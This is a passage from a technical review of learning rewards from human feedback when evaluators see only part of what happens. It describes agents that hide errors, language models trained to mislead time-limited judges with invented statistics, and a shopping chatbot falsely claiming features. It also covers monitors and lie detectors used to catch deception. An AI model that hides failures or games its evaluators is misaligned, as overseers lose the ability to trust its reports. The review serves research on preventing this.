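"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not require an intention to deceive. The theorem does not show how often a showy policy exists. No such policy would exist if the evaluator knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly about it, because her errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because she could then judge the policy without watching it.

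### Hidden errors and needless proof

In their first example, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, which subtracts 1 more if the installation fails. If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure.

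Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. Skipping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so a silent log has an apparent return of −2, the average of the two.

| Action | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
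| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator because a failure then leaves a silent log, for which the evaluator estimates a return of −2, instead of an error message, for which it estimates −4. The usual learner therefore hides errors, and the evaluator overestimates the learner's return by 1.5 on average.

A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If she gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, a silent log would look worse than an open failure. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and she gives a hidden failure a probability of 90%. Skipping CUDA is now the best choice, with a true return of 1, but its silent log has an apparent return of −4.4. Installing with errors logged has a true and apparent return of −2.5. This is the highest apparent return of the three options, so the agent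 attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

If success is possible at all, the usual learner never skips CUDA in this task, however trusting or suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than skipping, because it leaves either the same silent log as skipping or a message of success.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

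A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could look for rewards whose averages under those beliefs explain her answers. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on the CUDA task and a second task. In the second, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not see. If the log has no message, the agent may have installed NumPy or skipped it.

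| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Usual method | With beliefs modelled | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Skip | Skip |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Install with detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

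The usual method failed in all four cases. In the NumPy task, it led the agent to exploit a trusting evaluator by skipping the work, and to give a distrustful one a log she didn't want. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best action in three of the four.

In the remaining case, the evaluator's answers did not contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose she thinks both kinds of success are equally likely when she sees this message. Her answers then depend only on the average of the two rewards. The true rewards are both 10, but rewards of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for ordinary success have the same average, so they would produce exactly the same answers. A learner that settled on 20 and 0 would suppress errors. More comparisons would measure the average more precisely but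 could never separate the two rewards.

Lang and colleagues write this ambiguity as ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B turns the returns of state sequences into the evaluator's averages, so ker B contains every change to the returns that leaves those averages unchanged. The matrix Γ turns rewards for single states into returns, so im Γ contains every change to the returns that some change in those rewards could produce.

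In the NumPy task, only a change of zero is in both sets. Every log except the silent one has a single explanation. Comparisons of those logs determine the return for skipping NumPy, because that return is a sum of rewards that also appear in other episodes. The average for the silent log then determines the return for a quiet success. In the CUDA task, the ambiguity remains even when success is unlikely, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. So only the two NumPy results show that the evaluator's answers contained enough information.

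Comparisons of whole trajectories leave some ambiguity in the reward. This doesn't affect the optimal policy when the evaluator sees everything, but it can when the evaluator sees less than the agent. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a reward that fits the feedback under a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to a worse policy than ignoring what the evaluator can't see. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

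### Beliefs about features

In practice, the learner has no list of the evaluator's beliefs, and nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the robot is holding the object. The evaluator's judgement is then

apparent return = Σ (strength she believes a feature has) × (reward for that feature)

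Suppose the robot-hand task has two features, "near the object" and "holding the object". The evaluator compares clips in which she believes neither feature is present, only the first is, or both are. The differences between her judgements give the reward for each feature. The learner can then apply these rewards to what really happened, so a hand that merely blocks the camera gets no reward for holding the object. If she always believed that both features were present or that neither was, her answers would reveal only the sum of the two rewards. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

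This approach can also represent an evaluator's lack of skill. She may see a whole proof and wrongly believe it is correct. The learner can interpret her approval as support for correct proofs rather than for that proof, but to do so it needs information about both what she believes and whether the proof is correct.

The learner can use different features from the evaluator's, as long as a linear formula translates its features into hers in a way that agrees with her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest finding such features inside foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data), but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

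### From whole sequences to segments

Lang and colleagues' evaluator compares state sequences that cover whole episodes. An evaluator who compares segments can still average over what she cannot see, so each segment has an apparent partial return. The equation behind the theorem still applies if the return predicted by the fitted reward replaces the apparent return. A policy that is best only according to the fitted reward must still gain from overestimation or from avoiding underestimation. But some of the error may now come from how the learner divided judgements among steps, rather than from what the evaluator failed to see.

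The claim that unlimited answers lead to the policy with the highest apparent return does not carry over directly to feedback on segments. An evaluator's beliefs depend on what she has seen, so her judgements of separate clips need not add up to her judgement of the whole episode. For example, if a program that needs CUDA crashes an hour after a hidden failure in the CUDA installation, she can find the problem in the complete log. She cannot find it in a clip that ends before the crash, and if the clip starts after the installation, she may blame the program.

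Cutting the clips differently could sometimes reduce the ambiguity. The evaluator might think it 50% likely that the agent had suppressed errors before a success in one clip, and only 20% likely in another. Her judgements would then give two different weighted averages of the same two rewards, from which the learner could work out both. But the learner would have to know both probabilities accurately, and if they were close together, small errors in them would cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

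### People with a few minutes to check

The best-known test with people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward fitted to people's judgements. The researchers trained small language models of the time to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

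For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
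|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluator accepted an incorrect program from the trained model that passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected one from the untrained model that passed 58.3%. Evaluators made more mistakes even though they did not try less. They used the full three minutes for the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

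The training set-up weakens these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper does not mention it.

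Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward on a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. When both Llama 3.1 and the reward model had the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

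The judgements Wen and colleagues collected still show that people with limited time can become worse at spotting a model's errors after it is trained. But for the stories, the errors seem to come more from training against a judge that could not see the evidence than from training against hurried judges. This makes the case more like the robot hand than the difficult proof. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often models learn to mislead a judge who has the relevant information and only lacks time.

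### Paying for a better view

The most direct remedy is to show the evaluator more, as OpenAI did with the white lines. If a full view is too expensive for every query, one can combine judgements based on a partial view with a smaller number based on a full view. Lang and colleagues suggest this, and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on language models.

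Their method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise deceptive responses. Flagged responses go to an expensive evaluator and the rest go to a cheap one. In the experiments, a program stood in for both evaluators. It chose a deceptive response over a truthful one 73% of the time when the classifier had missed the deceptive response, but only 12% of the time when the classifier had flagged it.

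If the classifier catches 99% of deceptive responses, the evaluators together choose the deceptive response in only about 13% of comparisons. But a reward model that can recognise the kind of lie the classifier misses may learn to score it above the truth, and training would then produce more of these lies. With a classifier that caught 99% of lies, the share of responses with undetected lies after training fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

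Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried giving every flagged response a low reward without consulting the expensive evaluator. This worked about as well when the classifier caught nearly all lies, but results varied widely when it caught fewer. Both versions need known lies to train the classifier, and these examples have to resemble the task. When they came from a different dataset, the classifier flagged so many truthful responses that the method became impractical. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with a different detector. It was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the programs from their own experiment.

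Li and colleagues add another AI system, a monitor, that reads the complete record of what the agent did and looks for deception. The agent's reward still comes from an evaluator who sees mainly the final outcome. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. The monitor gains a fixed amount c for exposing real deception, gets nothing for correctly reporting that there was none, and loses c for a false claim or a missed deception. The agent receives a penalty when the verifier confirms that it deceived.

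This removes the incentive to deceive if the penalty is large enough. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors makes the evaluator overestimate the return by 1.5 on average. By Li and colleagues' theorem, an average penalty above 1.5 is enough to stop the agent from hiding errors, provided the monitor and verifier make no mistakes. Failures happen half the time, so a penalty above 3 for each hidden failure is enough. If the verifier makes mistakes, the monitor still does best by reporting honestly as long as the average error in any score is less than c/2. If the agent has deceived, a true accusation should score 2c more than a false report of no deception. If it hasn't, a correct report of no deception should score c more than a false accusation. Two average errors of less than c/2 each add up to less than c, so they can't reverse the order in either case.

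Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On role-playing tasks, it beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception. It also beat the strongest alternatives by 15.3% on search questions and 39.8% on simulated shopping, counting only tasks that the agent completed without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. Unlike belief modelling, the method does not require a list of what the evaluator thinks, but it can expose only what the record contains. For example, a record of the simulated hand's position would reveal a false grasp. Even a complete record of a difficult proof would not help if the monitor and verifier could not follow it.

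### Judging after the consequences

Sometimes the evaluator gives her answer before the evidence exists. A customer may be pleased with a chatbot's advice on buying a television until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for feedback only after showing the evaluator what happened next. Waiting for real consequences could be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them.

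The evaluator no longer has to supply the bootstrapped return's estimate of what follows the segment, which the agent could influence, for example by praising a bad product. The simulation depends on what the chatbot told her only through the choice she made. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead her even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by raising her hopes. But training on an inaccurate simulation can still lead the chatbot to give bad advice.

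Researchers trained chatbots to advise customers who wanted a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but could not see the product details. Another language model played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true benefit fell below zero. One of these chatbots falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly answered that none of the available products had it.

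Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
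|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people gave the two chatbots about the same immediate ratings, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

The study is good evidence that hindsight can correct this kind of mistake, but shopping is an easy case because one fact determines whether the purchase was a success, and the customer soon discovers it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages. Hindsight also helps only if the consequences reveal what was hidden. For example, if nobody runs a program that needs CUDA, a hidden installation failure will still look harmless a month later.

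## When the evaluator knows things the learner cannot observe

An evaluator can also know more than the learner. She may have watched an earlier part of the episode or have a better view than the robot's camera, and she knows what she wants. The learner then has to fit a reward function to answers that depend on information missing from its data.

### Two situations with the same observation

Suppose a delivery robot carries a closed box to a customer. The reward is 2 for arriving with a parcel in the box, −2 for arriving with an empty box, and 0 for waiting. The evaluator watched someone load the box, so she knows whether it holds a parcel, but the robot's camera shows a closed box either way. This is an example of state aliasing, in which different situations produce the same observation.

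If the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model, she prefers arriving to waiting 88% of the time when the box is full and 12% of the time when it is empty. If half the boxes are full, she prefers arriving in 50% of all comparisons. A reward model that takes only the current image as input therefore gives arriving a reward of 0, and training it on more comparisons would not change that. The robot then has no reason to deliver a full box or hold back an empty one.

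The model fits the average of the evaluator's choices, which can give a different result from averaging the rewards. If the two arrivals had rewards of 4 and 0, the average reward would be 2. But she would prefer arriving 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall, and the reward that predicts 74% is only about 1.05.

The learner's history may help separate the two situations. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model the last four observations instead of one. They suggested using a recurrent network over the whole sequence for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. Early and colleagues later used one for their key-and-treasure task.

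Suppose a scale at the loading bay reads "heavy" for 90% of full boxes and 10% of empty ones. After a heavy reading, the learner can be 90% sure the box is full, so the expected reward for arriving is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. After a light reading, it is −1.6.

### Inferring the hidden state with an imperfect model

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that first uses recorded observations and actions to estimate how the hidden state changes and which observations each state tends to produce. For every trajectory the evaluator compared, the learner then updates its belief, the probability of each hidden state, at every step. Finally, it fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each step's reward is an average over the hidden states, weighted by that belief.

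In that analysis, the evaluator does not see the hidden state either. Her advantage is that she knows exactly how the world works, so she judges by the average reward under the correct belief. After a heavy reading, her answers fit a reward of 1.6 for arriving. Suppose the learner wrongly estimates that the scale reads "heavy" for 70% of full boxes and 30% of empty ones. If the rewards are x for a full box and −x for an empty one, the learner calculates an average of 0.7x − 0.3x = 0.4x. It sets this equal to 1.6 and concludes that x is 4, twice the true value. With more comparisons, the learner would estimate the 1.6 more precisely and become more certain of the wrong value of x.

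After a heavy reading, an evaluator who had looked inside the box would prefer arriving in 80% of comparisons instead of 83%, because one box in ten is empty and she knows which. From her answers, even a learner with a perfect model of the scale would infer rewards of about 1.8 and −1.8, so the theorem does not quite cover her case.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and they bound the error in the weights. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

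√d / (ρ√N) + TBε(1 + TBR/2) / (ρ√ζ) + R√ζ

Here N is the number of comparisons, T the number of steps in a trajectory, and ε the average error in the learner's beliefs. B and R limit the size of the features and the weights. The first term shrinks as the evaluator makes more comparisons, and halving it takes four times as many. The second term comes from the learner's faulty model of the world, and more comparisons do not reduce it.

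The third term is a by-product of the proof. Some features may always occur together, and then the comparisons cannot separate their weights. Zolnouri and Cayci add a constant ζ to their measure of error so that it still works in such cases. A larger ζ reduces the second term and increases the third. With their choice of ζ, the sum of the two terms shrinks in proportion to √ε, so halving their sum requires beliefs four times as accurate.

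The factor ρ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible difference between two trajectories' totals. With B = 0.1 and R = 1, 1/ρ is about 9.5 for trajectories of 10 steps and about 485 million for trajectories of 100 steps. Long trajectories are hard to learn from here because the logistic curve flattens at its extremes, as it did for long segments in Du and colleagues' analysis of thumbs up and down feedback.

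### The mixing condition

A faulty model adds a new error to the belief at every step, and these errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded, on average, if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two hidden states under the same action, where 1 means identical probabilities and 0 means no overlap. The number κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. If α is below 1, the expected belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error that one step adds. In the paper's four-state example, the overlaps are 0.71 and 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the multiplier is about 8.

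A high κ_P means that the hidden state soon stops depending on the past, so old mistakes stop mattering. The delivery robot fails this condition because its box never changes between full and empty, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict when the world is nearly deterministic. Still, the guarantee is hardest to get for hidden facts that last, which are the facts memory is most useful for.

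They tested the parts of the theory separately, on synthetic problems. In the first test, with 20 hidden states, the belief error rose at first, then levelled off. It was larger for larger α and roughly proportional to the error in the model. The second test fitted the model of the world to 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps. After 20 rounds, the error was about 42% of its starting value, while a reference calculation that approximated unlimited data reached 29%. This test used only five problems, all of which had passed checks that the theory's conditions roughly held.

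For the reward test, Zolnouri and Cayci imposed belief errors of 0.05 to 0.30 directly instead of having the learner infer anything. The reward error fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and it was generally larger when the beliefs were worse. That agrees with the theorem, but nobody has yet tested the whole process from recordings to reward. The bound is also too loose to predict the size of the error. Even at the smallest belief error, the full formula gives a bound of at least 8 regardless of the number of comparisons, while the limits on the features and weights already keep the reward error below about 4.5.

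### An evaluator whose state changes

The hidden state may also be in the evaluator's mind. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) consider a person whose reaction to a text shifts between amusement and frustration as she reads. Her judgement of the next sentence depends on that reaction, which the learner never observes.

They give an abstract example that one can picture as a lesson. A student wants her tutor to explain until she first nods, and to move on at every step after that. She starts out looking puzzled, and at each later step she is equally likely to look puzzled or nod. A three-step lesson can go in four equally likely ways:

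| Student's face | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Puzzled, puzzled, puzzled | Explain, explain, explain |
| Puzzled, puzzled, nod | Explain, explain, move on |
| Puzzled, nod, puzzled | Explain, move on, move on |
| Puzzled, nod, nod | Explain, move on, move on |

A tutor who remembers the lesson can satisfy her every time. A tutor who knows only the step number and her current face cannot tell the first row from the third at the last step, so he succeeds at most 75% of the time. Kausik and colleagues prove that no policy without memory can exceed 75% in their example, however much feedback it gets.

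The learner could treat each possible history as a separate state, but their number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this cost by using the fact that the world itself has no such memory. Their algorithm learns how the world changes from the current state alone, and uses histories only to predict judgements. Over K episodes, its cumulative regret grows at most roughly as

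(p · S · √(HA) + Σ √(d_E · d_C)) · √K

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and p is the number of times the evaluator gives feedback during an episode. The sum runs over those p times, and d_E and d_C measure how many different rules could connect a history to a judgement. The first term no longer grows exponentially with H, but the second still can if the learner knows nothing about how the evaluator's state develops.

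Frequent feedback can also avoid the need for exponentially many attempts. To open a four-digit lock with ten options per digit, a learner may need 10,000 attempts if the only feedback is whether the lock opened. If it hears a click after each correct digit, 40 attempts are enough. Kausik and colleagues prove that another algorithm can use the clicks even when some are too faint to hear, and that no algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many attempts when feedback comes only at the end. This favours judging segments over whole episodes when each judgement builds on the last.

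The results require the evaluator's internal state to be a fixed, though unknown, function of what has happened in the episode, so they do not cover a person whose mood also depends on something outside the episode, such as how well she slept.

### Raters who disagree for unseen reasons

When an evaluator's answer depends on something the learner cannot observe, nothing in the learner's data explains that answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

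Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the distraction, while the rest gain 20. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units on average, but 80% of users say no, so a single reward model trained on their answers scores mentioning the grant below leaving it out.

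Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of options comes up equally often, the learned reward ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of a = average over options b of P(a preferred to b)

Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in other Borda count elections. The learned ranking matches a ranking by average benefit if the hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. The theorem assumes that the model can give each option any score. A reward model that must compute a segment's score from its steps can't always do this, so its ranking may differ from the Borda count.

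Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the grant example, if low-income students gained 2 instead of 20, each user would give the same answer as before. But the average benefit would be −0.4, so leaving the grant out would be better. Numerical scores could reveal the difference if people use the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, however, that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences can itself be dangerous.

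Their remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each option. They tested it on a public dataset of chatbot responses in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which standard applied to each pair. The table shows how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

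| Training data and score | Preferred harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by the other. That rule suits a developer who already wants to prioritise safety. For the Pell Grant, the range would show that users disagree, but someone would still have to decide whose interests matter more.

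### Scripted teachers

A scripted teacher computes its answers from the true reward, so it is an extreme case of an evaluator that knows more than the learner. Much of the experimental evidence on segment length, credit assignment and query selection comes from experiments with scripted teachers. These teachers also score segments by the sum of rewards, which matches the assumption behind most reward models, whereas people may judge a segment by the decisions made in it or by what they expect to happen.

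For their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues built five imperfect teachers by changing one feature of a perfect one at a time. Each scores a segment of n steps as

score = β Σ γ^(n−t) r_t

where r_t is the true reward at step t. The constant β controls randomness. At 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows it always picks the higher score.

| Teacher | Change from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
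| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both segments are poor |
| Tying | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so later steps count more |

The short-sighted teacher puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The skipping and tying teachers use a threshold of 10% of the average total reward the agent currently gets over a segment of the same length. Their standards therefore rise as the agent improves, as people's did in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog.

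Wrong answers often hurt learning, but ties did not. Skipping queries did not cause the same harm either, and on the four-legged robot it was more useful than answering every query perfectly. Lee and colleagues tried softening each answer from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 so that wrong answers would do less harm, but this barely helped with the mistaken teacher.

These tests cover only some of the ways people differ from programs. The random and mistaken teachers' errors are independent, so with enough answers the better segment is still preferred in most comparisons, whereas an evaluator with a blocked view or a false belief makes the same error every time. Lee and colleagues also chose tasks with direct sensor readings and frequent rewards, so the teacher knows little about the robot's situation that the learner cannot observe, and state aliasing and hidden context hardly arise.

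In the 2017 robotics experiments, human answers were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, so a result that took 1,000 scripted answers would take roughly 1,000 to 2,000 human ones. But the contractors had a short written description of each task, so they were working towards nearly the same goal as the program that gave the scripted answers. Later tests with people are often small. PAWS, for example, was tested with ten people on two tasks.

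An exchange rate between the number of answers and their accuracy also makes sense only if extra answers can make up for the errors. When the simulated hand blocked the camera's view and seemed to grasp the object, collecting twice as many answers from the same viewpoint would only have strengthened the reward for blocking the view.

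## Segment rewards for language models and their agents

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A segment is a phrase, a sentence or a line of reasoning, and the trajectory is the full response. When the model works as an agent, for example by searching an online shop and buying a product, the trajectory covers the whole task. A segment can then be a passage of reasoning, a tool call or an action in the agent's environment.

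In standard RLHF, people compare whole responses, and the reward model gives each response a single score. The training algorithm attaches that score to the last token and gives every other token zero, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. In a response of several hundred tokens, one score therefore has to cover several hundred actions. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly claims that the water takes longer to boil, and the second correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature. A single reward of −0.35 does not show which sentence was wrong, but separate factuality rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 do. People also find it hard to compare long responses that contain different kinds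 of error.

### Learning a reward for each phrase

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, keep the ordinary comparisons of whole responses but learn a reward for each phrase. To find the phrases, they use the fact that a language model can usually predict the next token well in the middle of a phrase and less well at the start of a new one. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy

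H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. A new segment starts wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, six equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.79, which is enough for a cut, and five have 1.61, which is not. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average. A cutoff of 1.5 cut the text more finely and led to worse results.

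The reward model scores each segment in the context of the prompt and the preceding text. The score of a response with T segments is the average of their rewards:

score = (1/T) Σ r

The Bradley–Terry model then predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores, so nobody has to label individual segments. As with the robot clips, the reward model can separate good phrases from bad ones only because similar phrases occur in other responses.

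Christiano and colleagues used sums, but their clips were all the same length, whereas responses vary in length. Suppose one response has four segments with rewards of 1 and another has ten with rewards of 0.5. The longer response has the higher sum (5 against 4), but the shorter one has the higher average (1 against 0.5). Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data and warn that other datasets may need a different rule.

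However, they train the policy on the sum of the segment rewards, so the constant that comparisons of averages leave undetermined becomes a problem again. If it is positive, the policy can gain reward by writing more.

The rewards therefore need a sensible zero point, and typical rewards also vary with a segment's position in the response. Yin and colleagues give segment t of T the position p = t/T and fit two curves to the rewards of existing responses:

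Mean(p) = a₁ + b₁ log p

Std(p) = a₂ + b₂ log p

They subtract the mean reward at a segment's position from the segment's reward, then divide by the standard deviation at that position. If rewards for early segments have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and rewards for final segments have a mean and standard deviation of 1, a raw reward of 0.7 becomes +1 for an early segment and −0.3 for a final one. They then split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

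They tested the method on three chat benchmarks, with models from the GPT-4 family as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and gives a win rate corrected for length. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and gives a win rate against an early GPT-4. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations. The table shows results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
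|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Segments did best on all three benchmarks, but some of the gaps are small. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about two percentage points, which is more than the gap between segments and sentences there. On two other models, segments again beat whole responses and tokens on every benchmark. For the larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the Arena-Hard win rates were 30.4% for segments, 26.0% for tokens and 18.7% for whole responses, but the three MT-Bench scores were almost identical.

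A reward model has to be trained to score the same units of text that it scores during policy training. When Yin and colleagues scored segments with a reward model trained on whole responses, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.4%, below that of the untrained model, and responses shrank to a third of their usual length. When they used the segment model only to score whole responses, the results were about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The benefit therefore came from rewarding segments during the response with a model trained to score them.

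The results also depend heavily on normalisation. Without it, the AlpacaEval win rate was 19.6%, and with one mean and standard deviation for all positions it was 17.3%. The evidence for the even split among tokens is less consistent. Removing the split lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 26.0% but raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 39.1%, and responses were longer on both benchmarks.

### Labels on sentences and reasoning steps

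Yin and colleagues infer which phrases mattered. Wu and colleagues had already asked people directly, by having them mark errors in answers to factual questions. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each for a different unit of text:

| Type of error | Unit |
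|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer |

Annotators took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, roughly as long as they took to compare four answers in pairs, and they agreed with one another more often when marking errors. The model trained on these marks made fewer errors of all three types than one trained on the comparisons.

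A second experiment, on toxic language, isolates the effect of giving rewards earlier. An existing classifier scored the text, and the reward for each sentence was the toxicity score before the sentence was added minus the score afterwards. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total differs from a single reward at the end only by a constant. The most toxic of four responses averaged a score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The responses were at most 48 tokens long, so sentence rewards can help even with short texts.

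In mathematics, the natural segment is a step of reasoning. Labeling each step is called process supervision, and labeling only the final answer is called outcome supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. For process supervision, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. For outcome supervision, every step in a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right.

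The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often the answer was correct but the reasoning was faulty. Some models were given five worked examples in the prompt, and others were first trained to imitate human-written solutions. In every case, a reward model picked the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Starting point | Source of reward in training | Wrong answer | Faulty reasoning |
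|---|---|---|---|
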